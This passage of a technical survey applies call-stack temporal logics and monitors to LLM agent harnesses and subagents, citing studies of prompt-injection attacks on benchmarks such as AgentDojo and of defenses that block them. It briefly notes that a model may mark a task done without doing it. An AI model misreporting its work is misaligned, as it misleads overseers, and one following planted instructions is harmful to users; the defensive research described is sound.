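end → ((¬lock Sᵃ begin) ∨ ¬(¬unlock Sᵃ lock)).

When an invocation ends, either it has taken no lock since it began, or an unlock has followed the last lock. If we replace the second Sᵃ with a plain S, the requirement becomes closing in scope. To see why, suppose that an invocation ends with its own lock unclosed. No unlock has happened since that lock, hence none since the latest lock, and the new formula is false. Conversely, if the new formula is false when build ends, then the latest lock happened during build, and no unlock followed it. Whoever took that lock, build or something it called, has left it open. (The conjecture that CaRet cannot express closing in scope concerns the original logic, which has no "since".)

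In the monitor, the two requirements differ only in whether the second bit goes on the stack:

| Event of T | ¬lock Sᵃ begin | ¬unlock Sᵃ lock (on the stack) | ¬unlock S lock (not on the stack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 call build | true | false | false |
| 2 lock | false | true | true |
| 3 call test | true | true | true |
| 4 call fetch | true | true | true |
| 5 return fetch | true | true | true |
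| 6 unlock | true | false | false |
| 7 return test | false | true | false |

Just before event 8, build ends. The first column is false, so the verdict depends on the others. The monitor has restored the stack bit to the value it saved before test began, which is true, so local closing fails. The ordinary bit still reflects the unlock, so closing in scope holds.

A longer example concerns a critical task with two phases. Execution may enter the second phase only if four conditions hold:

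- The same procedure entered the first phase.
- It has released any resource it acquired since then.
- Its caller had approval.
- A procedure called safe_exec is on the stack.

The monitor for all four uses four ordinary bits and five on the stack.

Roşu and colleagues built the method into MOP, a framework that generates monitors from specifications and weaves them into programs. They cite an average overhead below 10% for MOP with other logics on large benchmarks, but they had not yet run large experiments to measure the overhead of past-time CaRet. Overhead matters because, they note, one application can have millions of monitors running at once, each observing tens of millions of events.

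### Provisional verdicts and early verdicts

A monitor that always returned "not yet known" would never be wrong, but would be useless. Decker and colleagues improve on such a monitor in two ways.

Their first monitor splits the verdict "not yet known" into "presumably true" and "presumably false". "Presumably false" means that a required event has not happened yet. For local closing on trace T, the verdict is "presumably true" after event 1, "presumably false" from events 2 to 7, and "false" at event 8. If the process crashed after event 5, the last verdict would at least show that a lock was still held.

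The monitor keeps a set of obligations, formulas that the coming events must satisfy. At event 2 of T, the lock creates the obligation ◇ᵃunlock. At event 3, the call to test moves this obligation onto the stack, where the unlock inside test cannot discharge it. "Return test" takes it off the stack but is not an unlock, so the obligation passes to the next event of build, which must exist. Event 8 is a return, so build has no further event, and the verdict is "false". Each stack entry also stores a provisional verdict on the obligations below it, so the monitor can give an overall verdict without searching the stack.

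The monitor is nondeterministic because it can follow either side of an "or" in the formula. Its output is the best verdict that any of these choices gives. Determinization works as for VPAs, with the outputs computed alongside. The construction covers CaRet's future operators but not its caller operators, and takes at most doubly exponential time in the length of the formula.

This monitor can be late. Consider the requirement

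□(lock → ◇ᵃ unlock) ∧ □(deploy → □¬unlock),

which combines local closing with a ban on unlocking once deploy has started. After "call build, lock, call deploy", the first part demands an unlock and the second forbids it, so the requirement is already lost. Each part on its own could still hold, and a monitor that tracks obligations without comparing them with each other reports nothing definite until build returns or somebody unlocks.

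To give the earliest verdict, a monitor must check after every event whether any continuation can still satisfy the requirement. Decker and colleagues start from a Büchi VPA for the requirement. An earlier result shows that a finite automaton can decide from the VPA's state and stack whether an accepting run is still possible. Reading the whole stack at every event would be slow, so the monitor stores the finite automaton's progress in each stack entry. A push extends this progress by one symbol, and the matching pop restores the progress from before the push.

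The resulting VPA accepts exactly the finite traces that can still be extended to satisfy the requirement. Because it reads finite traces, the standard construction can make it deterministic, whereas the original Büchi VPA cannot always be made deterministic. The monitor runs this automaton alongside a second one built for the negated requirement. The verdict is "false" if the first rejects, "true" if the second rejects, and "not yet known" if both accept.

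This works for all of CaRet and for any other requirement a Büchi VPA can express. The monitor is built once, before the run, which takes at most triply exponential time for a CaRet formula. The exponentials appear to come from translating the formula, storing the finite automaton's progress for every state, and determinizing. The paper reports no implementation or measurements, so it doesn't show how large the monitors are for short formulas.

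### Holding back a return

A harness can also use the monitor to prevent violations, by checking an event before carrying it out and blocking it if it would make the verdict "false". According to *Aspect-Oriented Runtime Monitor Certification* (2012), guards of this kind, built into a program around its security-relevant operations, are enough to enforce safety policies and some liveness policies. A safety policy is one where every violation occurs at a definite event in the run. A liveness policy requires that something eventually happens.

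In trace V, build tries to return at event 3 while test is still open. The harness can hold build's result until test returns, then write "return test" followed by "return build", so that the trace satisfies matched closing.

If build tries to return with the lock held, the harness must refuse the return and hand control back to build with a message about what is still open. Waiting would not help, because build has no further steps planned and nothing else is running inside it that could release the lock. If build is a language model, it may try to return the same result again, so the harness needs a limit on refusals. The model may also mark an item on its task list as done without doing the work, and the monitor cannot detect this.

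The greater danger is a subtask that never ends. If fetch hangs in trace T, the harness keeps test from returning, and therefore also build and whatever called build. None of them releases its locks, and the user gets no answer. Without the monitor, test might have returned early and left a fault in the log. The monitor prevents that early return, so the trace satisfies "no parent returns before its subtasks" but fails "every call returns". No monitor can refute the second requirement on a running trace, so this one never reports the standstill it caused.

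A deadline prevents this. When it expires, the harness cancels fetch, logs an aborted return for it, and then lets test return. If the harness cannot confirm that fetch has stopped, it must either hold test longer or release it with a warning to the caller. A short deadline cancels slow but healthy tasks. Deadlines should be shorter for inner tasks than for outer ones. Otherwise the deadline for build could expire first and cancel the whole job because of one slow download.

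Prevention also makes early verdicts more important. In the example with deploy, refusing build's return is useless, because the rules no longer permit the unlock that build needs. The harness should have refused the call to deploy. An anticipatory monitor would do this, because its verdict becomes "false" at that call.

Even that monitor checks only whether some continuation satisfies the requirement, not whether the harness can bring it about. Suppose only `test` can release the lock, and `test` may fail. Some continuation then satisfies the requirement, but the harness cannot force it. To guarantee success however `test` behaves, the harness would have to solve a game against its environment, which is harder than monitoring.

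A reporting monitor can run on another machine, lag behind or crash without disturbing the run it monitors. A monitor that holds back events must answer before each event can proceed, and if it fails, the harness must either stop the run or continue without protection. It cannot hold back some events, such as a crash or a result that a remote service has already acted on. Holding back therefore suits events that the harness itself carries out, especially calls and returns, and every wait needs a deadline.

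## Whether tool-calling agents need these logics

An agent's run is a nested word only if the harness logs it as one. The language model proposes tool calls, and the harness carries them out. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this division as a formal system with a model, a tool runner and a runtime. The harness should write every event in the log, since the model's output can report a task as finished when it was never started.

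### From an agent's log to a nested word

The three kinds of event correspond to things a harness does anyway:

| What happens | Kind of event |
|---|---|
| the harness starts a subagent, or a tool that can start other work | call |
| the harness hands the result to the agent that asked for it | return |
| the harness runs a tool that starts nothing, such as lock or unlock | internal |
| the model edits its task list, the user approves an action, or the harness refuses a proposal | internal |

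Under this mapping, trace T could come from an agent called build that starts a subagent called test. Fetch is a tool that makes no calls of its own, so the harness could log it as one internal event. But if the harness logs a separate call and return, a fetch that hangs leaves a pending call that shows where the run got stuck. A single record of both the arguments and the result is complete only once the result arrives, so a fetch that hangs may leave no record at all.

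Coding agents already delegate in this way. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a documentation page for the coding agent Claude Code, describes delegation as a call to a tool named Agent. The subagent works in its own context and returns only a summary, so the parent's conversation shows the call and the return but none of the subagent's steps between them. A checker therefore needs one log that covers all the agents.

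*AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) runs each tool call inside a worker agent, which can start its own workers. Only return values in a declared format reach the agent that made the call. This is meant to improve security by keeping instructions planted in a web page within the worker's memory. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants such instructions in the data agents read, isolating the workers reduced the attack success rate to 2.19%, and adding the system's other checks reduced it to 0.78%.

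### What holds whatever the model does

A model checker needs a finite model of the program, and nobody has a usable one for a language model. We can do without it by letting the language model choose freely at every step and modelling only the harness. As a recursive state machine, an agent that can start copies of itself looks like this:

```
enter  ──► decide
decide ──► tool ──► decide
decide ──► [helper: agent] ──► decide
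decide ──► exit
```

The language model makes the choice at "decide". If a requirement holds on every run of this machine, it holds even when an attacker controls the model, as long as the harness behaves as drawn.

Suppose the tools include lock and unlock. Matched closing, in the form that allows open calls, holds because an exit always leads back to the latest open call. Closing in scope fails because the language model may take the lock and then choose "exit" without releasing it. The harness doesn't prevent this, so a monitor has to check each run. We can't infer from this counterexample how often a real model would do so.

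The harness can also block an invocation from exiting while a lock it opened is still open. With this guard added to the machine, closing in scope holds whatever the model does. "Every call returns" still fails, since the model may use tools forever or keep starting helpers. To exclude those runs, the harness needs limits on steps and nesting, deadlines for tools, and a way to release the lock on the invocation's behalf when it reaches its limit.

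Some questions about the harness can be answered with simpler methods. Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, both have a built-in agent for exploring code, and in Claude Code this agent cannot write files. But if the explorer could start a general-purpose agent, that agent could write files for it. The formula □(write → ¬◇⁻explorer) forbids this. If each type of agent always has the same tools, we can check the requirement by drawing an arrow from each type to the types it may start and the tools it may use, then looking for a path from the explorer to the write tool.

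*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) treats the language model in the same unrestricted way but uses a type checker instead of a model checker. Its agents act by writing Haskell programs, and the harness runs a program only if it has the expected type. Zhou et al. show that every property the type system guarantees for ordinary programs also holds for programs that call agents. Their proof treats the language model as an arbitrary function from prompts to programs.

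One such property is that every entry in a bibliography comes from the database DBLP. In a test with 100 topics, their agent produced no false citations among 925, while an ordinary agent with web search produced 19 among 1,002. The guarantee doesn't cover whether the papers are relevant, because that depends on the model's choices.

### Limits on nesting

There is a good reason to doubt that agents need a stack-based logic at all. If subagents never nest more than three deep, a finite automaton can remember every possible stack, and matched closing becomes a regular property. Many current systems do limit nesting:

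| System | Limit on nesting | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | `agents.max_depth` | 1 |
| EffGen | `max_sub_agent_depth` | 3 |
| OpenClaw | `maxSpawnDepth` | set by configuration |
| ELBA | a bound on each agent call | set by configuration |
| LCM | no number; each nested delegation must narrow the task | – |

The value for Codex comes from OpenAI's *Subagents*, as of June 2026. Codex counts the main session as depth 0, so under the default limit the main session may start subagents, but they may not start their own. OpenAI advises keeping this default unless a task needs recursive delegation, because deeper nesting can multiply the number of agents and the cost. *EFFGEN* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) presents EffGen, a framework for agents built on small language models. The agent OpenClaw enforces its limit by withholding the tools for starting subagents from any agent that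 has reached the limit.

In ELBA, a Haskell system by Zhou and colleagues, each agent call has a number n, and the program that the model writes in response may only contain agent calls with smaller numbers. A call with number 0 fails. Codex has a similar limit, but nesting means something different in ELBA. An ordinary agent reads a result and continues at the same depth. To read a result before deciding what to do next, an ELBA agent writes a program that fetches the result and passes it to a new agent call. Ten such reads in a row can nest ten calls deep, so a limit of 3 would end many simple tasks early.

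*LCM* (Ehrlich and Blackman, 2026), a memory system for coding agents, restricts delegation without a numerical limit. A subagent that starts another subagent must state which part of the work it hands over and which part it keeps, and the harness rejects the call if it would hand over everything. The rule doesn't apply to the main agent, to tasks split into parallel siblings, or to read-only exploration agents, which cannot start subagents.

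Ehrlich and Blackman argue that delegation must end because every step makes the task smaller, but this follows only if there is a smallest possible task. An agent could keep "check the wording" for itself and pass on the rest, and each agent after it could do the same. Ehrlich and Blackman saw no runaway delegation in their evaluation, which supports the rule in practice. But even if every run ends, there is no fixed limit on how deep runs can go. The pigeonhole argument against finite automata therefore still applies to LCM, though it no longer applies to Codex or EffGen.

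### What a finite automaton has to store

Suppose there are five types of subagent. A stack with at most three of them open is a list of up to three types, so there are 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 possible stacks. An automaton for matched closing, in the version where every call must return, needs a different state for each of them, because the returns that correctly close one stack are wrong for every other. The same holds if the automaton must also remember, for each open subagent, whether it has a lock of its own to release:

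| Maximum depth | Stacks of types | Stacks of types with one lock bit each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 11 |
| 3 | 156 | 1,111 |
| 10 | 12,207,031 | 11,111,111,111 |

A running monitor saves no memory by using a visibly pushdown automaton (VPA) instead of a finite automaton, even though the finite automaton has 12,207,031 states and the VPA stores at most ten symbols at depth 10. The finite automaton can record its current state in 24 bits, while ten stack symbols take 30 bits because each symbol needs three bits to distinguish five types.

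The VPA for matched closing needs far fewer rules than the finite automaton. It has ten, one for each possible call and return, and they are the same at every depth. Written out as a table, the finite automaton needs an entry for every combination of state and call or return, about 122 million in all.

### Writing the requirements in LTL

LTL can't express every regular property, so a depth limit alone doesn't settle whether LTL is enough. It is enough for matched closing, because first-order logic can define matching when depth is limited, and LTL can express whatever first-order logic can express about the order and labels of events. At nesting 0, a call x matches a later return y if only internal events lie between them. At nesting k, x matches y if every call and return between them has a partner, also between them, that it matches at nesting k − 1. The depth limit ensures that this definition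 stops after a fixed number of steps.

The general translation from first-order logic into LTL is impractical because it can make a formula longer by a tower of exponentials. The state count doesn't rule out a short formula, since an LTL formula can be exponentially shorter than the automaton it describes, and twelve million states is fewer than 2²⁴.

In practice there is an easier way. A harness that enforces a depth limit knows the current depth, so it can write that depth on every event. Let the label d mean that d calls are open, counting a call that is just starting or about to end. Matched closing then needs this formula for each name x and each depth d:

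□((call ∧ x ∧ d) → (¬(ret ∧ d) U (ret ∧ x ∧ d)))

After a call at depth d, the next return at depth d must have the same name as the call. Checking this takes one formula for each name and depth. In trace V, "call test" and "return build" are both at depth 2, so the formula for test at that depth fails. Five names require 15 formulas if calls nest up to depth 3, and 50 if they nest up to depth 10. CaRet needs five formulas, one per name, at any depth.

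Closing in scope takes only one formula for each depth:

□((lock ∧ d) → (¬(ret ∧ d) U unlock))

On trace T, the lock has depth 1, and the unlock at event 6 comes before the return at depth 1, so the formula is true. To require local closing, we replace "unlock" with "unlock ∧ d". The formula is then false on T, because the unlock has depth 2.

Monitoring these formulas also takes little memory. The monitor stores one bit for each formula, recording whether something is still pending. If it runs 50 formulas side by side, it needs 50 bits and doesn't have to build the automaton with twelve million states.

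So the objection is right for a harness with a small fixed limit, where LTL is enough for these requirements. The depth labels partly replace a stack, but someone has to regenerate the formulas when the limit changes, and OpenClaw applies a changed limit even to existing sessions. A CaRet formula or a small program with a stack doesn't depend on the limit, so either is safer in such a system, and one of them is necessary in LCM.

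### Rule languages for agents

Most rule languages proposed for agents treat a run as a flat sequence. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, defines an agent's plan as a finite sequence of actions, in which delegating a subtask is a single action. It finds that runtime monitoring is the most mature way to enforce rules, but that its guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches of a run.

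*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) adds values and quantifiers to LTL on finite traces. Each event is one tool call with its name, arguments, result and position. A rule can require that a citation eventually follow every search, or that every file name in the final answer have appeared in some tool's output. A run's compliance score is the fraction of rules it satisfies, weighted by importance.

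Elkoussy and Perez tested seven language models on 12 kinds of artificial task, with 360 runs for each model in each setting. The tools had names such as tool_a and did integer arithmetic, and correct runs took between 2 and 50 calls. In one setting, the harness blocked a forbidden call and warned the agent, but allowed the call if the agent repeated it unchanged. Compliance improved for five models, while the other two, both strong models, did slightly worse. A stricter setting ended the run after repeated violations. It was the worst of the three for four models, because those agents had no chance to recover.

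They also trained a small model using the score as a reward. On types of task not used in training, its share of correct answers rose by 38 percentage points and its compliance by 17.5. This is good evidence that such scores can teach a model to follow a procedure, but the experiment used only artificial tools and short training tasks.

Kamath and colleagues designed Agent-C to prevent violations. Its rules use the words Before, After, Forall and Exists, and can refer to the result of an earlier call and to the current contents of a database. One rule from a shop requires an agent to look up a customer by email before looking up an order, and the order must belong to that customer. While the language model is writing a tool call, a solver checks whether the call would break a rule. If it would, the system makes the model write a different call.

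On τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service tasks, Agent-C raised the share of runs that followed the rules from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Agent-C blocks whatever its rules forbid, so the 100% only confirms that the enforcement works. The agents also completed more tasks while following the rules, which is more informative: the rate rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. Enforcement doesn't always help in this way. Dantas and colleagues describe another study on the same benchmark, in which the safeguards stopped 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents finished fewer than 5% of tasks correctly and safely because they found other unsafe ways to proceed.

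Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, use an existing logic, metric first-order temporal logic, which has quantifiers over values and can set time limits, such as "the user agreed within the last 24 hours". They wrote five general rules, each requiring earlier approval for a risky kind of action, and used the monitor MonPoly to check recorded runs against them. No agent ran during the study. The recordings came from AgentDojo and from STAC, a collection of attacks that chain harmless-looking calls.

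| Recorded runs | Runs in which a rule fired |
|---|---|
| STAC attack chains | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |
| successful AgentDojo attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| harmless AgentDojo runs | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |

Two other monitors flagged the same 347 chains, so the result doesn't depend on one tool. But the AgentDojo recordings contain no approvals, so the rules fired on every risky action in them, and Kekatos and colleagues note that a list of keywords would have worked as well. In the banking tasks, the rules fired in 97.4% of the successful attacks but also in 79.2% of the harmless runs, because ordinary banking tasks move money too. Missing log entries limited this study more than the logic did, and richer rules about nesting would have had the same problem.

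These languages differ from CaRet in what they can relate:

| | What one event records | Compares unlimited values | Relates a call to its own result | Covers what happens in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLTL | a tool call with its result | yes | yes | only with identifiers |
| Agent-C | a tool call with its result and the tools' state | yes | yes | only with identifiers |
| rules checked with MonPoly | a risky action or an approval | yes | only with identifiers | only with identifiers |
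| CaRet | a call, a return or an internal event | no | yes | yes |

Keeping the call and its result in one record is simple and sufficient for a tool that starts no other tasks. But if the call starts a subagent, that record has no place for the events that happen while the subagent runs. "Every subtask closes before its parent returns" then can't be translated directly, because the trace doesn't give the parent or the subtask a separate beginning and end.

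### Identifiers instead of a stack

If the harness logs starts and ends as separate events and gives every task its own identifier, quantifiers can do the matching. Let call(c, p) mean that task p starts task c, let ret(c) mean that c ends, and let ◆ mean "now or earlier". Matched closing becomes

∀p ∀c □((ret(p) ∧ ◆call(c, p)) → ◆ret(c)).

When a task ends, everything it started must already have ended. On trace V, build starts test but ends before test has ended, so the formula fails. The formula still works when two invocations have the same type, whereas CaRet first needs a program to compare identifiers.

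Quantifiers can also inspect the call stack. In a run where only one agent works at a time, the callers of an event are the tasks that have started and not yet ended. "Only delete within an approved task" is therefore

□(delete → ∃c (¬ret(c) S approved_call(c))),

where approved_call(c) marks the start of an approved task c, and S is the "since" of past-time monitors. Once agents run in parallel, an open task need not be a caller, and the rule has to follow the parent identifiers.

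A logic with quantifiers can compare values from an unlimited range, so it can express requirements that CaRet cannot, such as that an agent release the same lock it took, or send money only to an account it found in the user's address book. CaRet can express such a rule only if the harness makes the comparison and records the result as a label.

Comparing values is safe only if the rule also specifies where a value must come from. In the study by Kekatos and colleagues, an attacker could plant one line of text and stop a simple check on the origin of data from firing on 94% to 99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The attack stopped working once the rule tied the value to the lookup that produced it, which requires knowing which result belongs to which call.

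CaRet needs no identifiers, because it recovers the matching from the order of events. This helps with older logs that record only event types, provided that each return closes the latest open call. CaRet also allows proofs about a harness before it runs, because model checking covers every choice the language model could make, even if the harness is recursive. If formulas can quantify without restriction over an unlimited supply of identifiers, no algorithm can decide in general whether a formula is satisfiable, so the same kind of proof is available only for restricted formulas. This is a reason to prefer CaRet for proving properties of a harness with unlimited nesting, but a team that only wants to check runs loses little by using identifiers.

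### Delegated authority and the call stack

Stack inspection looks like a natural way to check delegated authority, since an agent should not be able to gain rights by passing a task to a subagent. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) tracks the chain from the user through the main agent to the subagents. Each new agent gets only the permissions that both its parent and its own role have, and prohibitions accumulate along the chain. The user's session also has budgets, including a limit on the chain's depth.

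An agent may therefore delete files only if every agent on its chain may do so. If the harness logs the whole run as the outermost call and puts the label may_delete on each call whose role permits deletions, this is CaRet's stack inspection:

□(delete → ○⁻□⁻ may_delete)

The checker can avoid searching the stack at every deletion by keeping track of the current set of permissions. At each call it saves the set and removes whatever the new role lacks, and at the return it restores the old set. A VPA can do this when there are finitely many permissions. ELBA gets the same effect from types, which only let a parent give a subagent rules at least as strict as its own.

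Stack inspection misses a different kind of violation. Suppose that no run may both read confidential data and send a message outside the company:

```
1  call assistant
2    call reader
3      read payroll       confidential
4    return reader
5    send message         external
6  return assistant
```

At event 5, only the assistant is on the stack, and it may send messages. The reader has returned, so a rule about the current callers cannot take event 3 into account. Muruaga therefore checks prohibited combinations against the history of the whole session. Plain LTL is enough for this pair, and the rule is ¬(◇confidential ∧ ◇external). If only reading before sending is dangerous, the rule is □(confidential → □¬external). A finite automaton can check either formula, however deeply the calls nest.

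A limit on the number of actions doesn't depend on the call stack either. If a session allows three irreversible actions, one taken by a subagent still counts after the subagent returns, so the harness needs an ordinary counter. In CaRet terms, permissions depend on the caller path, while prohibited combinations and action limits depend on the whole trace.

Muruaga tested the system by inserting an attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate call. The results thus don't depend on whether a model would have resisted the attack:

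| Attack | Succeeded before | Succeeded after |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, sending data out | 75–100%, depending on the domain | 0% |
| destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| manipulating data | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The last two rows show the effect of a separate rule that limits the agent to the task the user declared. The remaining attacks are harder to exclude because a rule about authority doesn't check whether a permitted action is the right one. The protection also lowered the agents' task completion rate over 949 combinations of a task and an attack, by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another.

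These benchmark attacks go through one agent's tool calls, so they mainly test the session and task rules. The evidence for the chain of permissions is a proof that the set of resources an agent can reach never grows from one agent to the next, and 99 test scenarios with chains of depth 2 to 8.

ELBA can handle the payroll example without banning the combination for the whole session. Using an existing Haskell library, it attaches labels to data and keeps a current label for each computation, updating it as the computation reads data. A subagent can run in isolation, so that the parent has the same label after the subagent returns as it had before the call. This is the same saving and restoring that a VPA does at calls and returns. The subagent's result comes back sealed, with its own label. The assistant could pass the sealed result to a tool that checks the label against the recipient.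 If the assistant opened the result, its own label would become "confidential" and it could no longer send messages outside the company.

Zhou and colleagues tested the labels against planted instructions on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, and forced the subagents to obey the attacker. With the rules on, all 735 attacks failed for each of four language models, compared with 425 to 621 with the rules off. The rules also blocked legitimate work, so the agents completed only 294 to 351 of the 735 tasks with them, compared with 494 to 558 without them.

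## Subagents that run in parallel

Suppose a parent agent P starts two subagents, A and B, which work at the same time. A finishes first, then B, then P:

```
1  call P
2    call A
3    call B
4    return A
5    return B
6  return P
```

This trace should satisfy matched closing, because every child ends before its parent. But when "return A" arrives, B is on top of the stack, so the matching pairs event 4 with event 3, and event 5 with event 2. The names disagree in both pairs, and a monitor for matched closing reports a fault at event 4. If B had finished first, the monitor would have accepted the run, so its verdict depends on the order in which the subagents finish.

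Interleaved calls can also make a checker accept an action it should forbid. Suppose the user approved A's task but not B's, and B deletes a file between events 3 and 4. "Call A" is still open then, so it is on the caller path of B's deletion, and the rule □((call ∧ delete) → ◇⁻approved) allows the deletion. If A and B have the same type and the log records only types, the names on a wrongly matched call and return agree, so the checker reports no error but applies a post-condition for A's task to B's result.

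Such traces arise in ordinary use of LCM, Ehrlich and Blackman's memory system for coding agents. Its Tasks tool takes a list of two or more independent tasks, runs them as parallel subagents and returns their combined results to the parent. Another tool, agentic_map, starts one subagent for each item in a file, and each subagent can start a map of its own. An agent could map over repositories and then over the files in each repository. The number of subagents depends on the data, so nobody can fix it in advance.

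A simple repair is to sort the log. If each event is labelled with its agent, a program can group A's events together and B's events together, which gives "call P, call A, return A, call B, return B, return P". This is properly nested again, and B's caller is now P. But sorting loses the relative order of events in different subagents. If A and B both held the same lock at one time, then in the sorted log A would release it before B took it. Sorting can also hide the fault we want to find. In "call P, call A, call B, return A, return P, return B", P wrongly returns before B does, but the sorted log is the same as before.

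### One nested word for each agent

We can instead keep a separate nested word for each agent and link the event that starts a subagent to the subagent's first event. Starting a subagent is then an internal event of the parent:

```
P:  call P ─── start A ─── start B ─── ... ─── return P
                  │           │
                  │           └──► B's first event ─── ... ─── B's last event
                  │
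                  └──► A's first event ─── ... ─── A's last event
```

*A Navigation Logic for Recursive Programs with Dynamic Thread Creation* (Lakenbrink, Müller-Olm and colleagues, 2023) uses this structure for programs with threads, which run side by side, each with its own call stack. Its logic, NTL, has CaRet's three ways of moving within a thread and adds moves between threads. The operator ○ᶜ moves from an event to the thread it starts, and ○ᵖ moves from anywhere in a thread to the event that started the thread. The formula □ʳφ means that φ holds at every event of the current thread from now on, and at every event of the threads those events start, directly or indirectly.

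One of their examples is a server whose main thread starts a worker for each request. Workers may come only from the main thread, and only when it has accepted a request:

□ʳ(worker → ○ᵖ(main ∧ accept)).

Another rule allows the program to start workers only while a certain bookkeeping procedure is on the stack:

□ʳ(○ᶜworker → ◇⁻bookkeeping).

NTL also has fixed points, which can repeat different moves in any order. This lets us repair the approval rule:

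□ʳ(delete → μX.(approved ∨ ○⁻X ∨ ○ᵖX)).

The part after the arrow holds at an event if "approved" holds there, or if the same formula holds at the event's caller or at the event that started its thread. Checking this formula at B's deletion leads back to P and never to A, so A's approval no longer counts for B's deletion. The check uses the call stack as it was when P started B. An approved call still counts even if it has since returned, which can happen if P doesn't wait for B.

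Lakenbrink and colleagues check NTL on dynamic pushdown networks, which are finite models of programs whose threads can call procedures recursively and start new threads without limit. Model checking takes time exponential in the formula and polynomial in the model, as it does for LTL on recursive models with a single thread.

This low complexity comes from leaving out the order in which different threads take their steps. Lakenbrink and colleagues point out that a model with this order can often encode whether two context-free languages have a common member, which no algorithm can decide. In their structure, every event except the first has exactly one predecessor, so threads can branch off but never rejoin. Without the order between threads, an NTL formula can require that B ends, but not that B ends before P returns.

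Nguyen and Touili had already studied CaRet on such networks in *CARET analysis of multithreaded programs*. They assign one CaRet formula to each kind of thread and ask whether the program has a run in which every thread satisfies the formula for its kind. They prove that this is decidable. The formulas must hold for all the threads that start in one particular run, and threads that never start don't matter, so checking each kind of thread separately isn't enough. Their construction records which threads each thread starts and requires a successful run from each of those as well.

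Each basic statement in a formula may depend on the state of only one thread. If it could depend on the states of two threads at once, the problem would be undecidable, even for LTL. Threads may share locks, provided that each thread releases its locks in the reverse of the order it took them and never takes a lock it already holds. With arbitrary locks, no algorithm can decide even whether the program can reach a given state.

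Nguyen and Touili aim to detect malware, and their example is the email worm Bagle. Its main thread starts one thread that waits for commands, one that reports the infection to a list of websites every ten minutes, and one that searches the disk for email addresses. The formula for the main thread describes a program that requests the name of its own file and, after that call has returned, adds the name to the list of programs that start with the computer. Checking whether some run fits a description suits malware detection, but a rule for agents has to hold on every run, and NTL's model checking determines whether it does.

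### Several stacks in one trace

To compare agents, we have to keep their events in one sequence, but we can still avoid false matches by giving agents separate stacks. A multi-stack visibly pushdown automaton assigns every call and return to one of its stacks. Suppose P and A use the first stack and B uses the second. Then event 4 pops A from the first stack, event 5 pops B from the second, and event 6 pops P from the first, so each popped name matches the agent that returned. The automaton can also record in its state whether the second stack is empty, which lets it report a fault if P returns while B is still open.

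This works as a monitor if the number of agents is fixed. But there is no general algorithm for checking a property over all runs of a model, because emptiness is undecidable with two stacks. Bollig (2008) remarks in *On the Expressive Power of 2-Stack Visibly Pushdown Automata* that this is easy to see. The standard argument uses the two stacks to hold the tape of a Turing machine, with everything to the left of the machine's head on one stack and the rest on the other. To move the head to the right, the automaton pops a symbol from the second stack and pushes it onto the first. The automaton's state keeps track of the machine's state. The argument still holds when pushes and pops must be visible, because the trace lists them. The automaton accepts some trace exactly when the machine halts.

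Bollig proves that these automata are also not closed under complement. The usual way to check a requirement is to search the model for runs that violate it, but with two stacks there may be no automaton that accepts exactly those runs.

Decidability returns if we limit how the stacks interact:

| Restriction | The trace above | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| at most k switches from one stack to another | 4 switches | model checking is EXPTIME-complete |
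| at most k phases, with pops from only one stack in each | 3 phases | model checking is 2EXPTIME-complete |
| the second stack may pop only when the first is empty | not allowed | emptiness takes polynomial time for a fixed number of stacks |

The first two results come from *A Note on the Complexity of Model-Checking Bounded Multi-Pushdown Systems* (Bansal and Demri, 2012). Both are for an extension of CaRet in which each abstract operator is labelled with the stack it follows, and both treat k as part of the input. For the restriction to phases, Bollig reports an earlier result by La Torre, Madhusudan and Parlato that the automata are again closed under complement among traces with at most k phases, although they still cannot always be made deterministic.

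The third restriction doesn't suit parallel subagents. In the example, B returns while P is still on the first stack, and swapping the roles of the stacks doesn't help, because A returns while B is still open.

A limit on switches is useful for finding faults. A search with k = 4 examines every run with up to four switches, but it proves nothing about runs with more switches. Parallel agents switch often. Two subagents that alternate after every event make 199 switches if each has 100 events. The limit also restricts the number of agents, since a run with k switches can use at most k + 1 stacks. If every subagent has its own stack, an LCM map over 500 files needs at least 500 switches, counting the one from the parent to the first subagent. *Context-Bounded Analysis For Concurrent Programs With Dynamic Creation of Threads* (2011) defines a model with limited switches for programs that keep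 creating threads. The threads share global variables, and each switch is an explicit step that interrupts one thread and resumes another.

### Workflows written as message charts

Agents on separate machines may have no common log. Each agent knows only its own events and what the others have told it. A message sequence chart describes such a run with a line of events for each agent, called its lifeline, and an arrow for each message. One event comes causally before another if we can get from the first to the second by moving forward along lifelines and arrows. If there is no such path in either direction, the chart doesn't specify their order.

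*Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) describes ZipperGen, a framework based on such charts for programming groups of agents. The programmer writes the whole workflow as one text, which specifies who sends what to whom and which agent decides each branch or loop. ZipperGen then derives a separate program for each agent. These programs can't deadlock, so agents never wait forever for messages that nobody will send.

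To achieve this, ZipperGen adds control messages. Suppose A tosses a coin before each round of a loop to decide whether to continue, and B performs one step per round. The derived programs include a message from A to B after every toss, because B cannot otherwise determine how many steps to perform. In another example, a planner sends a plan to a reviewer and an executor, who both report to an orchestrator. The planner also tells the orchestrator whether there will be a review, so that the orchestrator reads the right report first even if the executor's arrives earlier.

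The guarantee doesn't depend on what the language models answer. A model can even write the workflow while the system is running, provided the text passes the syntax and type checks. Waiting for subagents is easy to express. If the workflow has A and B each send a result to P before P's last step, the program derived for P waits for both messages. No monitor is necessary, but a guarantee about message order doesn't cover the quality of the results.

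### What an agent knows when it decides

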